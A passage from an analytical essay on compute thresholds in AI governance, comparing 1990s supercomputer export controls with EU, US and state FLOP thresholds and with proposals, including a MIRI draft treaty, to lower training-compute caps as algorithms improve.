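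Congress added a check in its defence authorization act for fiscal year 1998. Before the line for sensitive countries could go up, the President had to send Congress a report covering three matters:

1. how far computers between the old and new levels were available from other countries
2. every military use that the newly freed computers could serve
3. what those uses would mean for US national security

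Exporters also had to notify the Commerce Department before they sold fast computers to tier 3 countries. If the Defense, Energy or State Department objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence.

In practice the reports dealt mostly with the market. The August 2000 report relied on manufacturers' forecasts for the next six months, which were for a four-processor machine of about 24,000 MTOPS and then an eight-processor machine of 26,000, so the administration set the limit at 28,000. The report left out what clusters could do and addressed only 22 of the 172 military uses known to run at or below the new level. It also said that most of the countries concerned were unlikely to be able to make effective military use of the computers. But the Defense Department had based that section on the 1998 follow-up study, which stated that it lacked the information to judge this.

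The January 2002 increase also relied on a forecast, this time that machines with 32 Itanium processors would be widely available. IT World Canada's *GAO* reported that only one of the ten companies GAO surveyed had such a machine. GAO called the increase premature and warned that it would let countries of concern buy computers that they had struggled to build themselves. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report for the February 2006 change did not fully meet the three requirements either. GAO had suggested in 2002 that Congress insist on full compliance before any further increase, but nobody acted on this.

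These audits show that the government did little analysis of the security risk, but not how much harm the higher levels did. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, and buyers in tier 3 obtained many machines that officials no longer reviewed. In the clearest known failure, exporters broke the remaining rules by sending 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

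### What differs for AI

Faster hardware raised the lower bound of the range, and the export line moved up with it. Algorithmic progress lowers the upper bound instead, so a line meant to prevent a sensitive use has to come down too. Goodman and colleagues wrote in 1995 that better algorithms and software reduce the computing an application needs. They also reported the claim that scientists with poor hardware find better algorithms to compensate, much as people now argue about DeepSeek. But they expected military requirements to fall only slowly, while the speed of uncontrollable computers was rising quickly. In AI, the compute needed for a given capability appears to be falling by 3x to 10x a year, while chip speed grows by about 1.7x a year.

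When both changes happen at once, the range shrinks from both ends. Let U be the size of cluster that a dangerous training run needs and L the largest cluster that can escape inspection. If better methods divide U by g each year and faster chips multiply L by h, the range closes after

t = ln(U ÷ L) ÷ (ln g + ln h)

In the earlier example, a capability needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP. About 16,000 H100s could train it in a year, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation. If inspectors reliably miss clusters of up to 100 chips, and newer chips are no easier to find, the upper bound is 160 times the lower one.

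| What changes | Years until no workable line remains |
|---|---|
| Chips only, 1.7x a year | 9.6 |
| Methods only, 3x a year | 4.6 |
| Chips at 1.7x and methods at 3x | 3.1 |
| Methods only, 10x a year | 2.2 |
| Chips at 1.7x and methods at 10x | 1.8 |

With chips at 1.7x and methods at 3x, the two bounds meet at about 520 H100-equivalents. From then on, any cap low enough to prevent the capability would be too low to enforce, so violators could ignore it. Raising the line, as the US government did, would make the cap enforceable again but would still allow the capability.

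Export controls survived this problem because they protected many uses. When ordinary computers became fast enough for one use, officials could stop protecting it and keep protecting more demanding ones, and new technology kept creating more of those. Goodman and colleagues proposed a list of protected uses, from which officials would remove each one that buyers could carry out cheaply on uncontrollable machines. A treaty meant to prevent a single capability, such as superintelligence, can't give up that capability and still serve its purpose. Once uncontrollable machines are powerful enough to produce it, the treaty needs another means of control.

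Industry pressure would also work against an AI limit. Computer makers wanted a higher line, so they had reason to demand reviews and supply the market forecasts that justified raising it. An AI limit would have to be lowered over time, which AI developers would have reason to oppose. The necessary evidence is also harder to get. Goodman and colleagues thought officials could update the lower bound quickly and cheaply from sales literature and trade publications. To lower an AI limit in time, officials would need to track the upper bound, which means knowing how little compute a dangerous capability now takes. GAO repeatedly found that this part of the analysis was missing.

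## The EU and US legal thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

The export rules on supercomputers required sellers to apply for a licence. The AI laws that set a compute threshold are less demanding. A developer may train a model of any size, but once a training run exceeds the threshold, the developer must notify an authority, test the model, report incidents or publish safety documents. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in the main American rules.

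### What each threshold triggers, and who can change it

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Testing for these is slow and open to dispute, so the Commission presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

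The presumption will sometimes be wrong, and the Act allows for errors in both directions. A developer above the threshold can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. An annex lists what it should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data and the number of users.

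Article 51(3), in the July 2026 version published as the European Commission's *Article 51*, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this by delegated act, a form of secondary law that the European Parliament or the member states can block but don't have to approve. The article sets no timetable for reviews.

The EU AI Act doesn't settle whether its 10^25 FLOP threshold should rise or fall. It lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to change the threshold, which suggests lowering it so that it keeps catching the same capabilities. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, which have been getting larger. Heim and Koessler interpret this standard as changing over time, arguing that lawmakers who meant the leading models of 2024 would have included a date. On that view,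 the threshold should rise. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) supports their interpretation, since it describes updates as a way to keep singling out the most advanced models.

The EU threshold has not changed so far, and the July 2026 text of the AI Act still sets it at 10^25 FLOP. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

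President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the US threshold at 10^26 operations. Companies training models above it had to tell the government their training plans, report how they protected the models' parameters, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10^23. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to update these conditions "as needed on a regular basis", and Heim and Koessler thought officials should check them at least every couple of months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone had changed the 10^26 threshold. The Biden administration's last AI export rule, the Diffusion Framework, also used 10^26 to identify models subject to controls, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

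States also took up compute thresholds. California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Pistillo and colleagues describe an unusual rule in the bill, under which fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have created a new covered model. The bill's successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework.

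From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses a 10^26 FLOP threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

### More models cross the line each year

More models exceed a fixed compute threshold as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They started from the world's total AI compute because they expected it to be easier to forecast than individual models. They assumed it would grow about 4.1x a year, a weighted average of a published forecast (3.4x) and the growth in their historical data (6.3x). They allotted 40% of that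 compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

They then had to divide this compute among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, the share of each year's training compute that went to models of size m or smaller roughly followed

share = (m ÷ M)^k

where M is the size of the year's largest model and k is close to 1. With k = 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest use 90% of the compute, and those in the next factor of ten use 9%. Kumar and Manning assumed that the largest model would take between 5% and 50% of the year's total, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values. The table gives their median results.

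| Models counted | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 90% interval for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 23 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 0 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total by year's end | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 | 9–56 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year | 31 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 7–35 |

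The EU line gains 22 models in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The formula for compute shares explains the pattern. If k = 1 and the largest model takes a share s of the year's training compute, the number of models trained above a line L in that year is

ln(M ÷ L) ÷ s

When M grows fourfold a year, the count rises by ln(4) ÷ s each year. At the midpoint of Kumar and Manning's assumptions, s is about 16%, so the count rises by about nine models a year, close to the increases in the table.

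The same formula applies if the threshold moves with the largest run, which Kumar and Manning call a *frontier-connected threshold*. In their example, a regulator would identify the largest existing model every three months and apply its rules to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. M ÷ L is then always 10, and the count is ln(10) ÷ s, or about 15 a year, however much compute the world has. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number, but it is stable only if s is. If one company pulled far ahead and its largest model took half of the year's compute, only about five models would qualify.

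Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside their 90% intervals. This supports the method less than they suggest, because they set the ranges for k and s using data from the same years. The underlying database also lists only notable models, so the true totals are probably higher. But the count also includes models that nobody offers in the EU, which the AI Act doesn't cover, and image and video generators, which it may not cover.

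Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They also suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year, or tying it to the largest known training run or to the trend in large runs. They wanted to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but in the median forecast, 24 models already exceed 10^26 by the end of 2026, and 27 exceed 10^27 two years later. To keep the total near 25, the Commission would have to raise the threshold about tenfold every two years, or 3.2x a year.

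### Capable models appear below it

Better training methods are a reason to lower the thresholds. DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B were all strong models in 2025, and each took between 3.8 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to estimates used by MIRI's researchers. Those figures are at most half the EU threshold and a twentieth of the US one.

EU negotiators agreed on the 10^25 FLOP threshold in December 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability has since fallen by a factor of 3 each year, a developer in August 2026 could match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOP using about 5 × 10^23. At a factor of 10 each year, about 2 × 10^22 would be enough, although nobody has shown that this rate lasts that long. Under the slower rate, lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^23 would make it match the same capability as in 2023, but it would cover many more developers.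 In Kumar and Manning's data for 2023, 4 models were above 10^25, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23.

Improvements after pre-training make the mismatch worse. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning, tool use and similar methods can add as much capability as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The EU counts the compute used for fine-tuning, but in 2024 this was usually too small to change a model's total much. Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators could allow for such future improvements by setting thresholds about ten times lower than they otherwise would.

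A threshold tied to the largest training run does not offset gains in algorithmic efficiency. If the largest runs grow 4x a year and methods improve 3x a year, a capability that needs exactly the threshold amount of compute today will need 1/12 of the threshold after one year and 1/144 after two. This relative threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady, but a given capability falls below it much faster than it would fall below a fixed threshold.

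Algorithmic progress can even be an argument for raising a threshold. Heim and Koessler note that better methods let startups and academics do more with a training run of any given size, so more of them may want to train models above the threshold. That would raise their compliance costs and the regulator's oversight costs. A single threshold therefore can't both track a fixed capability and keep the regulator's caseload small.

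### The arguments of Hooker and Ball

Sara Hooker's 2024 paper, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, is the best-known case against these laws. She doubts that compute is a good measure of risk, partly because small models often outperform much larger ones and developers can improve a finished model with little additional training compute. She would at least prefer thresholds that change over time, combined with other measures of risk.

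In his 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, policy writer Dean Ball puts more weight on incentives. He compares compute thresholds with American bank rules that depend on how much capital a bank holds. Banks generally want to grow, so they accept stricter rules as they get bigger. AI companies already want to use less compute because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason.

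Ball argues that if governments raise the threshold as the frontier advances, it will cover only the largest companies, which he thinks already take safety seriously, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities without oversight. If governments leave it at 10^26, he expects it to eventually cover much of the industry. He would drop compute thresholds as a trigger for regulation and rely on existing law, voluntary technical standards and better testing practices.

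His evidence is uneven. He cites a Cohere model that beat the original GPT-4 with about 1/18 as many parameters, but parameter count doesn't determine training compute, since a developer can train a small model on far more data. His prediction about a fixed line also looks too strong for this decade. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, in an industry that releases thousands.

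Heim and Koessler argue that a developer can't simply choose to use less compute, because with the methods available at any one time, a smaller run gives a weaker model, and a more efficient method would be worth adopting for the savings alone. This argument holds for a company whose run is many times the threshold, but it is weaker near the threshold. A developer could stop at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, and lose almost no capability. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that any definition of training compute encourages designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose.

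The main reply to both critics is that the threshold is only a first filter. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should attach light duties to crude measures and heavier duties to precise ones, and they give examples from other fields. US environmental regulators carry out a full risk assessment only where a pollutant exceeds a set concentration. EU law requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks, although platforms do not become dangerous at exactly that number.

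Erben and colleagues add that the EU threshold doesn't have to be perfect, because the Commission can designate models that fall below it. But they give Hooker some support by writing that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, before reasoning models spread. Heim and Koessler had expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually.

Ball disagrees with Heim and Koessler less than his title suggests. He would still allow reporting requirements at "frontier compute" levels, the part of the policy they defend most firmly. They differ on whether a compute threshold should also trigger testing and security duties. Ball thinks the largest companies do enough testing on their own. Heim and Koessler answer that governments may want to check what those companies say about their models and make sure every company at the frontier does the tests.

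### Why a filter can age and still be useful

A filter for the most advanced models has to catch a dangerous capability when it first appears, whereas a ban has to stop everyone who tries to reach it afterwards. If a company first reaches some capability with a run of 10^26 FLOP, EU law requires it to notify the Commission. The Commission can then use the one or two years before others can reach the same capability with less than 10^25 FLOP, the critical period that Heim and Pilz describe. Under a treaty ban on large runs, the limit would fail at the end of that period.

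Mistakes in setting a compute threshold also do less harm when it serves as a filter than when it serves as a ban. If the threshold is too low, a developer does some unnecessary testing and can contest the presumption. If it is too high, the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. A ban allows neither correction unless its drafters add one.

The Commission's power to designate models below the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold gives regulators only limited protection against efficiency gains. A company that reproduces a capability with 9 × 10^24 FLOP has no automatic duty to assess its model's systemic risks or protect it from theft, although the model may be just as dangerous as the original. The Commission can designate the model only if it notices it, probably after release. A developer above the threshold, by contrast, must notify the Commission when it knows that a model will exceed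 the limit, which Erben and colleagues put at one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins.

The last reason is that the first model with a new capability may not be a large one. Early reasoning models owed some of their gains to a new kind of training on top of existing models, and the next such gain could come from a modest training run. A compute filter would miss it wherever the threshold was set. The clearest case is biology, where specialised tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for these tools at all.

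California's law is more vulnerable to these problems than the EU's because the state cannot designate models below its compute threshold. If a capable model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, SB 53 would impose no obligations on its developer until the legislature changed the definition.

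## Proposals to lower compute limits over time

California's compute threshold stays the same until the legislature changes it, and the EU's until the Commission does. Several people who want to ban large training runs have proposed a limit that falls as algorithms improve. Most of their proposals don't specify who would set each new limit or on what evidence.

### Ceilings that move down

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called this insufficient in a TIME article, *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2023, also circulated as *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*), and asked for an indefinite worldwide shutdown of large training runs. He wants governments to cap the computing power anyone may use for training, then lower the cap over the years "to compensate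 for more efficient training algorithms". Governments and militaries would get no exceptions. He considered an exception for AIs that only solve problems in biology, but would drop it if it complicated the rule even slightly. He did not specify where the cap should start, how fast it should fall or who should decide.

A draft treaty for a global compute cap, also from 2023, would ban AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems between that and a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP would have to show that they follow safety rules, for example on information security and outside audits. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, because dangerous systems will need less compute as algorithms and prompting techniques improve. They would also promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency to take over adjusting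 the thresholds. The agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. The draft has no rule for how the yearly meeting reaches a decision. If a meeting ended without a decision, the old thresholds would presumably stay in force.

That draft bans possessing and using systems above the compute limit as well as developing them, so lowering the limit could outlaw existing models. If the parties lowered it from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a model lawfully trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would become illegal to possess or use, although a newer, legal model might be more capable. The MIRI draft of 2025 avoids this problem because its thresholds apply only to training, so people could keep using older models.

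In "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes limiting all the computation behind a model's output to 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which a model runs to 10^20 FLOP/s. Both limits are "adjustable as appropriate". The speed limit restricts a finished model to roughly what 100,000 H100s could do, whereas the cluster cap in the MIRI draft slows large training runs. When Aguirre wrote, no developer had trained a model with that much computation, so the 10^27 FLOP cap would not have affected any existing system. He means it to prevent superintelligence. He doubts that a compute limit could prevent human-level general AI unless it was quite low, and to prevent that he would rely more on strict legal liability and safety regulation.

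An appendix to Keep the Future Human defines training compute unusually broadly. The total includes data preparation, fine-tuning and the compute another AI used to produce any of the training data. The count goes back through each earlier model until it reaches a point where a human significantly changed the input. The total for a small model distilled from a large one would therefore include the large model's FLOP. This would block one of the quickest ways for followers to get below a limit, if inspectors could establish where the training data came from.

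Aguirre accepts that better algorithms may make a lower limit necessary or make compute largely irrelevant. He cites a study that found the compute needed for image recognition fell 2.5x a year, and notes that a limit would not be useful for very long if the most capable systems followed the same trend. At that rate, his cap would have to fall from 10^27 to 10^26 FLOP in two and a half years. He thinks the caps would buy time, and that rules based on tested capabilities or risk might later have to replace them.

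His essay has no procedure for revising the caps, but it describes hardware that could implement a revision. A chip could hold a licence for a fixed amount of training and stop when that ran out, until the licensing authority granted more. The authority could then lower the cap by issuing smaller licences, without sending anyone to the site. If several authorities shared control, the chip would need signed permission from a set number of them.

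### The thirty-day procedure in the MIRI draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed procedure. It creates a Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates inspections and tests models under a director-general, and an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. The council appoints the director-general for four years and can recall them. An urgent change to a limit would go through these steps:

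1. The technical body finds that a limit has become too loose, for example by testing a new model or from a member state's intelligence.
2. If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general changes the limit at once, without asking the council. This power covers the run thresholds, the cluster cap and the boundaries of restricted research.
3. The change stays in force for thirty days.
4. The council decides whether to keep it. Each member has a veto.
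5. If both members approve, the change stays. If not, it lapses and the old limit returns.

The technical body proposes non-urgent changes, and either council member can veto them. Changes to the purpose of the rules or to the institutions need a formal amendment. A conference reviews the whole agreement every three years, an interval that Scher and colleagues think may be too long for AI.

Thirty days make little difference when progress is steady, because the compute needed for a capability falls by about 9% in that time if algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, and by about 20% if it improves 16x. The emergency power is more useful against a sudden discovery, such as another gain on the scale of the transformer's. It would be weak if the council then disagreed, because the limit would return to its old value and developers could still use the discovery. The draft has no rule on whether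 the director-general may issue the same change again on the thirty-first day.

Scher and colleagues count the need for consensus as a strength because it protects the thresholds from short-term pressure to relax them. But it also makes the thresholds just as hard to tighten. If the council can't agree, the thresholds stay the same, and developers can train more capable models under them each year as algorithms improve.

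The veto matters less for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, because inspectors from either country can refuse to approve them. If China vetoed a lower ban threshold, American inspectors could still reject, one at a time, the runs it would have banned. No such safeguard exists for runs below 10^22 FLOP, which need no approval, or for clusters under the cap. A deadlock over the approval threshold or the cluster cap would therefore do more harm.

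An earlier version made the numbers easier to change. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanied a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. It gave the director-general the same thirty-day power, but its Executive Council had 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. If they could not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those voting would decide, so the United States and China could both have voted against a lower limit and lost. Scher and colleagues defend the two-member council by arguing that the treaty can't work without those two countries and that a small body can act quickly, though a council of two is also more likely to deadlock.

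### What inspectors could learn from permitted runs

The technical body would get some of its evidence from training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which the draft permits under supervision. Before a run starts, the developer must submit the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors check that the code uses only methods on the draft's AI Technique Whitelist. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during and after training and test them to see whether the limits need revision.

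Over time, these tests would measure gains in efficiency. If a declared run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP reaches a certain score in the first year and a run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP reaches the same score in the second, efficiency at that scale has improved 3x. Epoch AI and other outsiders must often estimate a model's compute from public information, and they seldom see the code. Inspectors would know the compute and see the code, and could work out whether a gain came from better data, better use of an approved method or something new.

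MIRI explains that developers could use algorithms that existed before the agreement, while inspectors would flag any later ones, since the treaty restricts the research that produces them. A later algorithm would therefore be evidence of a violation. If scores rose and the code contained no new algorithms, the research ban might still be working, but the compute threshold would need to come down anyway.

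The two thresholds therefore depend on different assumptions, both of which MIRI calls gambles. The first is that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the algorithms and data available before the agreement. The second is that 10^22 FLOP would not be enough even with methods developed illegally since then. If the list works, the upper threshold should go out of date slowly, because lawful developers can't use the newest methods. The lower threshold has to be low enough to allow for secret research, because nobody checks the code of smaller runs. It is 100 times lower, which offsets about four years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year, or 20 months at 16x.

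Scher and colleagues expect supervised runs to keep the technical body only "somewhat" up to date. A group using an illegal method would not declare its runs, and a developer who knew that a good result would lower the limit would have a reason to hold back or to submit a mediocre model for testing. Old models can also improve without further training when somebody finds a better way to prompt them, so Scher and colleagues would have the technical body track these improvements too.

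### Four ways to set the next number

A *dated schedule* lowers the limit by a fixed factor each year. If the drafters assume a yearly factor a and the true factor is g, then after t years the limit is too loose by

(g ÷ a)^t

Suppose a schedule starts at 10^24 FLOP and assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, but the true rate is 6x. After three years, the schedule has lowered the limit 27-fold, to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Efficiency has improved 216-fold, so blocking the original capability would require a limit of 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP, one-eighth of the scheduled limit. The required limit is also below the 10^22 FLOP that the MIRI draft lets anyone use without approval, so the schedule would have to lower that threshold too.

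Even a schedule that underestimates efficiency gains this much would protect for longer than a fixed limit. For a capability that needs 500 times the limit today, the protection lasts ln(500) ÷ ln(g ÷ a) years, where g is the true annual rate of efficiency gains and a is the factor by which the schedule lowers the limit each year. At a true rate of 6x, the schedule would last nine years and a fixed limit three and a half. At 16x, the schedule would last 3.7 years and a fixed limit 2.2. These figures assume that governments lower the cluster cap too. Otherwise, at 6x a year, 16 unmonitored H100s could train the capability in less than five years.

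A schedule needs no votes after it is signed, and companies can plan for it. But it can't respond to a discovery, and if algorithms improve more slowly than the drafters assumed, it bans runs that pose no new danger. For example, a schedule that lowers the limit 6x per year would be 8x too strict after three years if the true rate of progress were 3x per year.

A *formula* would divide the limit by the measured efficiency gain. It should use the total gain since signature rather than add up yearly gains, so that a bad measurement in one year does not carry over into the next. Delay is harder to avoid. If measuring takes six months and each new limit stays in force for a year, the limit is always six to eighteen months out of date. It would be 1.7x to 5.2x too loose if efficiency improved 3x a year, and 2.4x to 15x too loose at 6x a year. The drafters could compensate by starting with a stricter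 limit.

Agreeing on the measurement is the bigger difficulty. Ho's interval for the yearly rate runs from 2x to 50x, so states could argue for the low end to get a looser limit or the high end to get a stricter one. A formula would settle this only if the parties had agreed in advance on the tests, the models and who would run the tests. Developers would also have a reason to make their models do badly on those tests.

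*Discretion* means officials set the limit when they think it necessary, as in the MIRI draft. They can react to a single discovery and use evidence that no formula includes, such as a tip from a researcher. But they can react too late or give in to pressure, and in the MIRI draft their decisions last only as long as the council allows. Aguirre's "adjustable as appropriate" is also discretion, but without a named official to exercise it.

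A *relative line* is set by reference to existing models. Kumar and Manning's threshold, for example, is a tenth of the largest run to date. It suits a reporting rule but would not work as a ban, because once the law stops the largest run from growing, the threshold stops moving and becomes an ordinary fixed limit.

Drafters could instead tie the limit to what a particular model can do. MIRI describes a similar aim of setting thresholds so low that nobody trains a model more capable than those from before the agreement. It thinks this might appeal to someone worried about job losses, for whom even small improvements matter. For example, negotiators might choose DeepSeek-R1 as the reference model and start with a limit of 10^24 FLOP. If a declared run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP then matched R1, the limit would automatically fall to half of that run's compute. This rule doesn't need an estimate of the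 yearly rate of efficiency gains, and the run that triggers a cut does little harm because people already have access to an equally good model. But the limit falls only after someone tries to match the reference model and reports the result, which doesn't show how much less compute would have been enough.

The table compares the designs in the case where everyone expected 3x a year and the true rate was 6x.

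| Design | What sets the new limit | State of the limit after three years | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule of 3x a year | The treaty text | 8x too loose | Can't react to discoveries |
| Formula | A measurement of efficiency | 2.4x to 15x too loose, depending on the date of the last update | The parties must agree on the measurement |
| Discretion | Officials, subject to a veto | Depends on how quickly they act and whether the council agrees | Deadlock leaves the old number in place |
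| Line tied to the largest run | The size of that run | 216x too loose, if the run is at the limit | Stops moving under a ban |
| Line tied to a reference model | The least compute known to match it | Close, if developers keep trying and reporting | Misses undeclared runs |

The designs can also be combined. A schedule could lower the limit by a factor of three each year, while a technical body could cut it further after a discovery. The limit would fall even when officials disagreed, and their judgement would matter only when progress was unusually fast.

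### Who could measure the rate

All of these designs except a pure schedule need someone who knows how efficient the best methods are, and the companies that develop those methods increasingly keep them secret. Outside researchers can study published models, but they can estimate little about unreleased methods from them. The developers know more, but if their figures determined the limit, they would have a reason to report slow progress.

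An inspectorate could see the code, and the approved list gives developers some reason to show it. A company could use a secret method in a run above 10^22 FLOP only if the method was on the list, and the technical body could hardly approve a method it had never seen. But under the MIRI draft, the technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. An American company that disclosed a method in order to use it would therefore be giving it to the Chinese government, and a Chinese company would be giving its method to the American government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification risks leaking sensitive information and that the agreement gives up the American lead in AI. A leak would also make the limit less effective, because more people would know how to train with less compute.

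The draft also provides ways to learn about methods that nobody declares. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum. These sources might reveal a major discovery, but they would seldom show whether it cut the compute needed by 2x or 10x. Governments would therefore have to set a lower limit to allow for secret methods. If they believed that a hidden project could be one year ahead of the methods they had measured, they would have to lower the limit by a further 3x if algorithmic efficiency improved 3x a year, or by 10x if it improved 10x a year.

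### Restricting the research

Scher and colleagues would also try to slow algorithmic progress itself. Their draft restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train in compute
- ways to train a model outside monitored sites, or to evade the run thresholds
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- more powerful or more efficient chip designs

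The technical body sorts work in these areas into controlled research, which it monitors, and banned research. States may not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, remains legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. The chip restrictions exist partly because an efficient data centre uses less electricity and is easier to hide.

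The main reason for the ban is that governments can't keep lowering the cluster cap indefinitely. Consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try. If restrictions on research slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5x a year, the cap could fall at the same rate for almost seven years before it reached a single chip, compared with two and a half years if progress continued at 3x.

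They also worry that an approach other than today's neural networks might need far less compute, in which case no limit on FLOP would help. They point out that AI systems learn from much more data than people need, which suggests that far more efficient methods exist.

The obvious objection to such a ban is that nobody could enforce it. Most of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took too little compute to need an inspector's approval, so monitoring compute alone would have missed them. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary hardware could work on a different approach to AI, but they reply that few people have the skills to advance today's methods. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. If researchers can no longer publish the work or get paid for it, Scher and colleagues think most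 of them are particularly likely to obey the law, though they expect most to obey it anyway.

That reply is stronger for research that builds on today's models, which needs experienced teams and often many chips, than for research on other approaches. Counting the critical people also gets harder with time. Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and any of them could become more skilled. An imperfect ban would still have some value, because even a partial slowdown in research makes a compute limit last longer.

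AI systems that do research are a more serious threat to enforcement. MIRI warns that the ban would become harder to verify if many people had access to a model that could do AI research. It is also easier to check whether somebody is training a new model than to check what an existing one is working on. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. The growth in OpenAI's use of AI coding tools for research suggests that this judgement is already out of date. Inspectors would now have to check what models are doing in data centres as well as what people are doing in laboratories.

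The draft also raises objections about freedom, because it would make it illegal to teach or publish some computer science. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that its definition of AI may be too broad and that restricting research is normally a bad idea. As precedent, they cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain facts about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, discovered them. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case. Scher and colleagues also cite American export rules on encryption, but these offer weak support for the approach because strong encryption spread around the world anyway.

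The power to track researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept this, but argue that the current course is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They suggest keeping the powers narrow, sharing control between countries and making the rules transparent. This answer will persuade only people who already think superintelligence is likely and dangerous.

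Some opponents of a pause say it would also hold back safety research, because work that makes AI safer is hard to separate from work that makes it more capable. They point out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had no general system to study and produced mostly theory. Researchers would be better off under the MIRI draft than they were then, since existing models would stay in use and the technical body could authorise larger runs for safety evaluations. But a researcher who found a safer training method that was also more efficient could need permission to continue, and might not get it.

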